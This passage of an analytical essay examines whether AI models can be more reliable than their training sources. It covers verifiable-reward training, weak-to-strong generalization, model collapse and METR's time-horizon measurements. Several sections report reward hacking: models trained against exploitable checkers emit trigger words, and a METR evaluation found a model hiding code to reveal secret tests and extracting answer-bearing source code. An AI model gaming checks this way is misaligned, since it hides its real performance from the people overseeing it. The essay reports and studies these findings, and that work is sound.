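| 1,000 | 3 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 1 in a billion billion |

Von Neumann calculated how large the bundles would have to be in a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every five microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, the computer would need about 14,000 lines in each bundle. Making the bundles a quarter larger would make it about 1,600 times more reliable. He thought bundles of this size were impractical with the parts available in 1952, but not necessarily with parts as small as the brain's.

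This works only if errors stay independent. When one organ's output splits into three lines, the three always agree, so a vote among them corrects nothing. Von Neumann therefore added a scrambling stage to each bundle to send lines with a common origin to different organs. He warned that without it, a network whose outputs feed back into its inputs could retain and repeat errors.

Scrambling can't help with a cause of error that affects every component at once. If a power surge flips all the lines once in every million operations, the system will fail at least that often, whether its bundles have 1,000 lines or 20,000. Von Neumann acknowledged that his assumption about errors was unrealistic, and he didn't attempt the calculation with a more realistic one.

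His result refutes the idea that a whole can't be more reliable than its parts. It shows less about whether a machine can be more reliable than its maker, because he assumed the network's plan was correct. The copies can outvote a faulty tube, but they can't correct an error in the plan, because they all follow it. If the engineer's plan adds two numbers that it should multiply, a multiplexed machine will reliably add them.

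### A teacher who doesn't believe the lesson

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives an example of a person whose statements are more reliable than her beliefs. Stella, a primary school teacher, is a creationist. She thinks the theory of evolution is false, but accepts that the scientific evidence supports it and that her own view rests on faith. She also thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her.

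Lackey argues that the pupils now know this, but that Stella doesn't know it because she doesn't believe it. Many philosophers had held that a speaker can pass on knowledge only if she has it. On Lackey's view, whether she can pass it on depends on whether her statements are reliable. Stella's are reliable because she bases them on the evidence rather than her convictions.

A defender of the older view can reply that the knowledge came from biologists, and that Stella only passed it on to her pupils. That may be right, and it matters for whether testimony can ever create knowledge. But a defender who gives this reply concedes that the pupils' beliefs can be more reliable than Stella's, because the reply depends on the biologists being a better source than she is.

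For language models, the example means that authors may write the truth more or less often than they believe it. Suppose a journalist believes in cough CPR but copies the American Heart Association's advice into an article. A model trained on the article learns from the better source. People who write encyclopedias, manuals and textbooks look things up, and editors correct them, so the corpus may be more reliable than its authors would be if questioned without their books. Text can also be less reliable than its authors, as when people who don't believe a story repeat it because it is funny.

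### The version of the principle that survives

The old principle is still partly true. If everything that shapes a mind comes through its maker, the mind can't contain more information about the world than the maker supplied. This is the data processing inequality again, and adding randomness doesn't change it. Any gain in reliability needs a source of correction, something that depends on the truth and affects what the finished mind does.

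The extra reliability can come from something other than the maker's judgement. The chess player gets it from the outcomes of games, von Neumann's circuits from the other copies, and Stella's pupils from the evidence that she follows but doesn't believe. It can even come from the maker alone. A clerk who usually adds correctly, and whose mistakes are unrelated to each other, could add each column several times and build a table from the most common totals. As with Condorcet's voters, the table would be more reliable than a single attempt, even though nobody else had contributed.

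The maker has to connect the source correctly. A designer who confused wins with losses would select the worst chess player instead of the best. But making this connection takes much less skill than playing well, and the connection can be quite unreliable. Suppose a new strategy wins 60% of its games against the old one, and the scorer writes down the wrong winner 30% of the time, at random. The new strategy would still be recorded as winning 54% of its games, and the machine would need only about six times as many games to establish that it is better with the same confidence. A scorer who is right 70% of the time can therefore help to select a player that almost never loses. This is relevant to developers who train models by trial and selection using fallible raters.

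Playing more games does not, however, correct a consistent scoring mistake. If the scorer always awards the game to the side with more pieces left, the machine will learn to hoard pieces and will get better at hoarding as it plays.

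## Whether training on checked results adds reliability the text did not contain

Ashby's chess player kept the strategies that won, and developers now train language models in much the same way. The technical name for the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works like this:

1. The developer chooses a problem whose answer a checker can test.
2. The model writes several attempts at it, often eight, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
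3. The checker scores each attempt, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with above-average scores become more probable and the others less probable.
5. The developer repeats this for thousands of problems.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the formula that a popular algorithm uses in the fourth step. An attempt with score $r_i$ gets the weight

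$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets a weight of +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.38. If all eight have the same score, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Information from outside the corpus enters at the third step. The model wrote the attempts using what it had learned from text, but the checker's verdict depends on whether the answer is right. If 60% of the worked examples in a corpus wrongly expand $a(b+c)$ as $ab+c$, a base model that copies these proportions gets the expansion right in 40% of its attempts. With a checker, those correct attempts get the positive weights, and training makes them more and more common. So if a checker exists and the model sometimes gets the answer right, checked training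 can correct a shared mistake, which pooling can't do.

In mathematics, the checker often compares only the final answer with an answer key, so the outside information may be additional human writing, though more careful. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong reference answers affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems. A checker that runs a program gets information from what the program does, although people usually choose the tests.

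### Learning Go without human games

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) shows that this kind of learning can produce a Go player stronger than any human without using human examples. Its developers gave it the rules but no records of human games. It began with random moves, played against itself, and learned from who won.

Language models learn under harder conditions than AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself. One side won every game, so every game helped to distinguish good moves from bad ones. A language model that makes eight attempts at a maths problem far beyond its ability scores zero on all of them, so the scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. A program that began by writing random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof to reward, which is why developers start with a model that has already learned from text. Medical advice also has no equivalent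 of the rules of Go, which determine exactly who has won.

### New ability or more dependable ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, doubted that language models were making discoveries like AlphaGo Zero's. They compared models before and after training on checked results using pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

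A made-up case with ten problems shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Before training, a model solves each problem 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 10%, but 256 attempts at each will almost certainly solve all ten. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises to 54%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 60%.

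Yue and colleagues also found that the starting models solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. The starting models gave high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training had mostly selected among solutions the starting models could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, improved the results however many attempts the models were given.

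*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* gives a reason why some solutions disappear. Training can reinforce a wrong approach until the model settles on it, before a rare correct one has been sampled and rewarded. A solution that appears in 2% of attempts is missing from about 85% of groups of eight attempts.

One objection to pass@k is that it gives credit for lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as correct only if the answer is right and a second model judges the reasoning correct. On this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

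They also proved that rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. If a share $p_c$ of the attempts reason correctly and the scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, those attempts get an average weight of

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

which is positive whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. If the answer key is wrong, however, faulty reasoning may match it more often than correct reasoning does, and training then rewards the faults.

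Lucky answers probably don't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read their starting model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Wen and colleagues relied on a model with only 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning, although they checked its reliability by hand.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the length of the training. A problem that a model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 1, so more practice on it can't raise that figure but can make the model's solutions less varied. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through their training problems, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems that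 the model had failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests. (Their scoring penalised wrong attempts, so the model could learn from eight failures.)

Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although a larger number of others stopped being solvable. The starting model may already have been able to solve a few of the newly solved problems occasionally, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

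Outsiders don't know exactly what is in a commercial training corpus, so it is hard to tell what is new to a model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating their own corpus of artificial word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations. They trained small models on it, then trained them on checked results at different levels of difficulty. On problems within the original range, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only just solve, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. The gains vanished when the practice problems were too hard.

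Training may also add ability when a model can use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia paragraphs. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts.

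| Problems | Starting model | After checked training | After imitating experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

Across both kinds of search question, checked training gained ten problems and lost two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 25 experiments. This is fair evidence of a small increase in ability, but it comes from one small model.

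### Why the first attempt matters

Pass@1 matters more than pass@256 to most chatbot users, because it measures reliability, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of capability. The imaginary model whose first attempts went from 10% to 54% right became much more reliable, even though it lost the ability to solve four problems. Someone with a good checker and plenty of computing power would have been better off with the earlier version.

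Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured how much of the gain in pass@1 is reliability of this kind. Yang compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from, all of which already wrote out long reasoning, and split each change into three parts:

- **Finishing:** the model answers before it reaches the limit on its output.
- **Reliability:** the model is right more often once it has finished.
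- **Reach:** the model solves problems that its starting model got wrong eight times out of eight, minus the problems it lost in the same way.

Under tight limits on output length, 82% of the change came from the trained models finishing more of their answers, and the starting models closed most of that gap when Yang allowed them longer outputs. Sixteen of the 20 trained models had started from models that nearly always finished within the limit used in training. On physics problems, reliability rose in all sixteen, by about three percentage points on average. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang resampled or read 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and only 3.5% were confirmed.

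Yang is an independent researcher, and the work is a preprint. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently. But Yang's comparison of 20 pairs of models is much better evidence than some other papers in this dispute offer. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive", but its test used 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 is a difference of one problem.

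The distinction between ability and reliability also becomes less clear on long problems, because more reliable steps can let a model solve a problem that it would not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts. If a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so even a set of 256 attempts will nearly always contain no success. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 98%, the model succeeds on 36% of its attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the apparent emergence of new abilities in this way.

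This works only if the model can put the steps together, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training on checked results could extend a model's ability from two-part problems to longer ones, but only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had better results with a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Their models solved larger puzzles than those in training and used solution structures they hadn't seen before.

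A higher score after checked training doesn't prove that the checker's information caused the improvement. Yang cites studies that reproduced much of the gain with other methods, including rewards that were deliberately spurious. In another study, from Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers replaced the whole answer key with a model's own wrong answers, and the final score on a standard maths test was only nine points lower. (About a sixth of the "wrong" answers turned out to be right.)

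Training on checked results may work by making a model favour answers it already found likely, much as a low temperature does. It would then be another way of pooling what the training text contains, and it would fail wherever the most likely answer was wrong. Researchers could isolate the checker's contribution by testing models only on problems where the starting model's most common answer is wrong.

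### From mathematics to facts

Most factual questions have no checker, so this training can make a model more reliable on them only if what it learns from maths and code carries over. Some of it carries over to nearby subjects. Nearly all of Yang's models whose training mix was reported had at most about 1% physics problems in that mix, yet they became more reliable at physics. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, however, practice at searching made no difference to performance in maths.

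Better reasoning could help a model explain why wings produce lift, because the corpus contains evidence from which it could work out the answer, but it can't help with a stranger's birthday that the corpus never mentions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both reason at length before they answer, yet they still got many of SimpleQA's short factual questions wrong. A model can therefore be very good at mathematics and still often make false factual claims. Finding out whether training on checked results made this better or worse would require testing the same model on factual questions before and after that training.

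Training on checked results could easily make a model less reliable. If a checker gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", eight attempts at a birthday the model doesn't know will usually all score 0, and the model won't change. But now and then a guess will be right by luck, and training will make guessing more likely. A developer can reverse this by scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0. If seven attempts then guess wrongly and one says "I don't know", the "I don't know" gets a weight of +2.65, the same as the right answer in the earlier example.

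A good checker is also harder to build for facts. According to Gupta and Joshi, checkers that compare answers by fixed rules accept 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, where people can word the same answer in many ways. Training with an inaccurate checker can damage knowledge a model already has. In one study they cover, a small model's score on school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% when researchers trained it with a faulty checker without correcting for the faults.

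### Satisfying the checker without doing the task

A checker can be wrong surprisingly often without ruining the training, if its mistakes are random. If it accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the useful signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a checker marks 40% of right answers wrong and 40% of wrong answers right, only a fifth of the training signal is left. Yet when researchers reversed the scores on 40% of the training questions, one model with 7 billion parameters rose from 5% to 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when every score was correct. The finished model was right more often than the checker that trained it, which was right 60% of the time. Developers can't count on models tolerating this much error, because a different model collapsed when researchers reversed only 30% of the scores.

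Checker mistakes that the model can trigger are much more dangerous. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted wrong responses containing the word "python". After training, the model answered only 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked properly, yet the altered checker would have kept marking its answers correct. In another study, the checker was a language model that readily approved stock openings, and 94% of the outputs of the model being trained turned into the phrase "Thought Process:".

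Leading models also find ways around tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

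The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the account before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

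These tests used a finished model, so they don't show that training on checked results caused it to cheat. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. But if a model found the same tricks during training and the checker accepted them, the fourth step of the loop would make them more common. The same problem arose earlier with the scorer who always awards the game to the side with more pieces.

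### When a student outgrows its teacher

Where no checker exists, developers depend on human raters, who become less reliable as the questions get harder. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this situation at OpenAI by using a weak model to teach a strong one:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. This was the teacher.
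2. They trained a large model on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. This was the student.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student had recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

A student that scores 75%, with a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 90%, has recovered half of the gap.

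Students nearly always did better than their teachers. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 to classify text, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers but over 40% from teachers nearly as strong as they were. The results were worst, at roughly 10%, when students predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Developers use reward models to make this prediction in post-training.

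Burns and colleagues think the large model already had most of the knowledge from its corpus, and the teacher's labels only showed it which task to do. If so, the large model is more reliable than its small teacher because of the text it was trained on, much of it written by people more skilled than the teacher. Burns and colleagues also point out that knowledge beyond human level might be harder to bring out, because the corpus contains no direct examples of it.

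Students also copied some of their teachers' errors. When the gap between the two was large, a student's accuracy often rose, then fell as it learned to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. On the text tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point required the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

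Later theory mostly agrees with these findings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes a student's limits mainly to the teacher's quality and to the goal of matching the teacher's labels, and warns against training for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The assumptions are essential because a student can also disagree by being wrong where the teacher is right.

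A weak judge can also limit a model trained on checked results. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model levelled off at a best score of 0.704 when its judge was a language model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 0.871 when the judge had 30 billion.

Early experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that students do better when the teacher's errors are hard to imitate. This resembles Krestnikov's contrast between random errors and false rules.

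### Training on unchecked output

In checked training, a model learns from its own attempts and a verdict on each. Without the verdicts, it learns only from its own output, which can make it worse. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes model collapse, an effect that Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024. When developers train each model on the output of the previous one for several generations, the models gradually forget the original data, and their outputs become uniform and often meaningless.

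Rare statements are especially likely to be lost. If 1% of a model's sentences about coughing describe the hospital practice, a sample of 100 sentences will contain none of them about 37% of the time. A model that learns from such a sample can't recover the practice, and neither can any model trained on its output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources of error: models that can't represent the data exactly and training that doesn't find the best fit. It concludes that collapse is inevitable if developers train only on model output.

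Other researchers replied that developers don't usually throw the original data away. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Imagine a chain of models that each have to learn one average from a batch of numbers, then produce a new batch of the same size scattered around their own estimate. If each model sees only the latest batch, every generation adds a fresh error of the same size, and after 100 generations the typical error is ten times the first model's. If each model instead sees all the batches so far, including the original one, the $i$-th generation adds only $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. The total can't exceed

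$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the first model's squared error, so the typical error never grows by more than about 28%.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports a similar proof for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. It also cites later work which found that collapse can persist even when real and synthetic data are mixed, or that keeping the old data only delays it. Each generation may therefore need fresh real data. The amount of fresh data also matters. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of one type of image generator, the output kept drifting when only 10% of each round's data was new and real.

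Keeping the original data limits the damage but doesn't make the later models more reliable. In the example with averages, no later model is expected to be more accurate than the first, because the extra batches contain no new information about the true average.

*SynthSentry* (2026) reports that training on synthetic data can again improve a model when some signal verifies the data. If a training set were made from the model's answers, the earlier checker would raise the share of right answers in it from 30% to about 96%, as it did before.

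People sometimes filter a model's output for correctness without meaning to. When a programmer runs a model's code and posts it online only if it works, the post contains information that the model didn't have. Posting a model's medical advice without checking it only adds another copy of that advice.

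## How reliable current models are, and how less reliable people can tell

Someone who asks a chatbot about a cough can't see how its developers trained it, so they need to know how often such answers are right and whether people's answers would be right more often. Studies of this lag behind model releases. The newest models in the main academic study of reliability date from the middle of 2026, but by early December the latest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*.

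### Facts from memory and from the web

Four leading models of late 2025 correctly answered between 37% and 71% of SimpleQA's short factual questions without a search tool. The questions cover so many subjects that few people could match even the lowest score from memory. But people often admit when they don't know an obscure date, whereas the best of the four models answered 28% of the questions incorrectly. A good reference work is also right about the facts it contains far more often than any of these models. On such questions, models probably beat the average author but fall well short of the best source.

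A search tool helps most when a model can't answer from memory, as with a birthday missing from the corpus or an election held last week, and much less when it can. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 described people and places about equally well with or without search. Search also adds steps, such as choosing a query, picking a page and reading it correctly, and a model may take different steps each time it answers the same question.

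### Asking the same question again

Rabanser and colleagues tested how much models' results change between runs. They gave two sets of tasks to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the model plays a customer service agent who can change bookings and issue refunds. Each model attempted every task five times, and then again with five rewordings of the instructions.

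The researchers set the temperature to zero where the developers allowed it, so in theory every run should have been the same. In practice, the hardware can round numbers slightly differently depending on, for example, how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one leads, and everything after it may then change too. (Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so their runs also vary for the ordinary reason.)

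Every model had low outcome consistency, and models often failed tasks they had solved on other runs. An overall score combining consistency, robustness and the quality of the models' confidence ratings improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

The score deliberately leaves out accuracy, so it doesn't measure whether models have become more reliable in the sense of being right. Suppose an old model gets half the tasks right every time and the other half wrong every time, while a new one has a 90% chance of getting each task right on any attempt. The old model has perfect outcome consistency, and the new one scores only 0.64. Yet the new model is right on 90% of first attempts, compared with 50% for the old one, and it gets 59% of the tasks right five times out of five, compared with 50%.

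Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Part of the reason may also be that a small model counts as consistent when it fails the same task every time.

The score for rewording is a model's accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, so a model that fell from 80% to 68% would score 0.85. Most models still performed well when a tool timed out or a database's fields were renamed, but many did worse when the instructions used different words for the same request, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The latest models handled rewording somewhat better.

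These tests show that current models are less dependable than their best performances suggest. People also give different answers on different days, and the tests had no human participants, so the results don't show whether a human assistant would be more dependable.

### Tasks that take hours

METR measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail at it. Here "long" means long for a person. A model with a time horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

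1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success for tasks of each length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it passes through 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the length. If $t$ is how long the task takes a person and $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the probability of success is

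$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. The tasks must be about a fifth as long for the model to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%. The 50% horizon is closer to a measure of capability, and someone who can't easily check the result should care much more about the horizon at a success rate of 80% or higher.

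If the curve kept its shape, a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would imply a 95% horizon of about half an hour and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were longer and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon even shorter.

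METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, which contains few long ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the lengths of the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured. The result can also depend on how METR counts cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

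The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The people who set the times had no background in the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need far less time.

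A horizon also doesn't show how a model's reliability compares with a person's. METR computes the length of a task only from successful human attempts, which leaves out how often people failed. An expert might get only four in five of the three-hour tasks right too.

On 20 November, METR published a new report with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

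Figures from inside AI companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work the agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

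In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the critic Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Naam calculates that extrapolations of METR's chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of the gap comes from a difference in whose working time is measured. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster than METR's participants. Dividing Mythos's 80% horizon by ten gives about 19 minutes, which is close to the OpenAI figure. But by October OpenAI's agents were probably more capable than Mythos had been in the spring, so the difference in people is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The rest may come from the messiness of real work, since METR had already found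 that messiness lowers success rates.

### Whether models' mistakes are scattered

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in 2025 that models make mistakes differently from people. In passages reprinted in Slashdot's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, they say that someone who makes mistakes in calculus is also likely to answer "I don't know" to calculus questions. They say a model's mistakes come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around topics, so it might correctly explain what makes a product profitable and then make a mistake about what money is. They add that a model is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

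If a model's mistakes were scattered at random, they could occur in any subject, but they would be easy to remove. Random errors cancel out in a vote, so a user could ask the same question several times and take the most common answer.

In METR's data, GPT-5 tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks rather than at random. The model had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so it succeeded about half the time on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. If each of six runs were a separate coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. But GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. Voting across runs could help only with the remaining third, where the results were mixed.

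Failures also cluster by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. Some of the difference may come from the length of the tasks, but it would be unlikely if errors were spread evenly over everything a model does. Kim and colleagues found that different models also share many mistakes.

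The claim about confidence is somewhat better supported. Rabanser and colleagues asked each model after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models, especially Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. But even a well-calibrated model may not be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

Rabanser and colleagues call a model's ability to give its successes higher confidence ratings than its failures discrimination. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a model that rated everything the same would score 0.5. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. A model that is wrong about an open-ended task may therefore sound as sure as one that is right, as Schneier and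 Sanders said.

I suspect models' mistakes look random because the limits of their abilities are not where people expect. Someone who can cancel a subscription can also end a plan, and someone who can launch a training run can usually write the code around it. People use these regularities to guess what a colleague can do, and the same guesses fail for models. The failures have a pattern, but users have to find it by testing.

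### Judging something that may know better than you

Measurements of this kind require someone to decide which answers are right. If the model is more reliable than that person, the measurement will be wrong in a way the person can't easily detect.

The philosopher William Alston discussed a more general version of the problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Suppose someone tries to show that their eyesight is reliable by keeping a record: on Monday they seemed to see a red car and there was one, on Tuesday they seemed to see a dog and there was one, and so on. A long record of successes would support the conclusion, but they confirmed each success by looking, so every entry assumes that their eyesight is reliable, which is what the record is supposed to test.

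The argument isn't circular in the usual sense, because its conclusion isn't one of its premises. Alston thought the argument could even justify its conclusion, provided that eyesight is in fact reliable. But someone who trusts a crystal ball could keep the same kind of record, checking each of the ball's answers by consulting it again, and would also find no errors.

An expert who marks a model's answers is in a similar position. Suppose she answers a set of yes-or-no questions and is right on 90% of them, while the model is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

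$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

When graded against her own answers, she scores 100% and the model scores 86%. Another model that had learned to repeat all her opinions would also score 100%, even though it would be right 90% of the time.

This complicates one result in METR's November report. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models fell short of human performance at scoring philosophical arguments. They may well be worse at this, but if the standard is capable people's opinions of the arguments, a model that judged philosophy better than those people would also fall short.

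In another task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. There is less reason to doubt their judgment here, since they were the intended users and had reason to want a good design. They could still have missed one whose value wasn't obvious.

Alston's problem has no complete solution, because people have to trust some of their abilities to test anything. But they can check an answer without trusting their own ability to produce it. A poor forecaster can check an election forecast by reading the result, and a person who could never find the factors of 2,021,027 can check a proposed answer by multiplying 1,009 by 2,003.

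### Waiting for the outcome

In a forecasting tournament, people and programs give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, and the organisers score them when the results are known. A common measure is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The scorer needs no skill at forecasting, and no model could have copied the answers from its training data, because nobody had written them yet.

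From January to April 2026, the forecasting organisation Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots, 62 of them its own, forecast 297 questions that were settled by May. The professional forecasters it used for comparison still did better than the bots. Metaculus scored entrants by how much better their forecasts were than other entrants' forecasts, and the ten best bots scored from 13.2 to 18.9. Their confidence intervals were about 8.5 points wide on average, so nearly 300 questions were too few to determine which of the ten was best.

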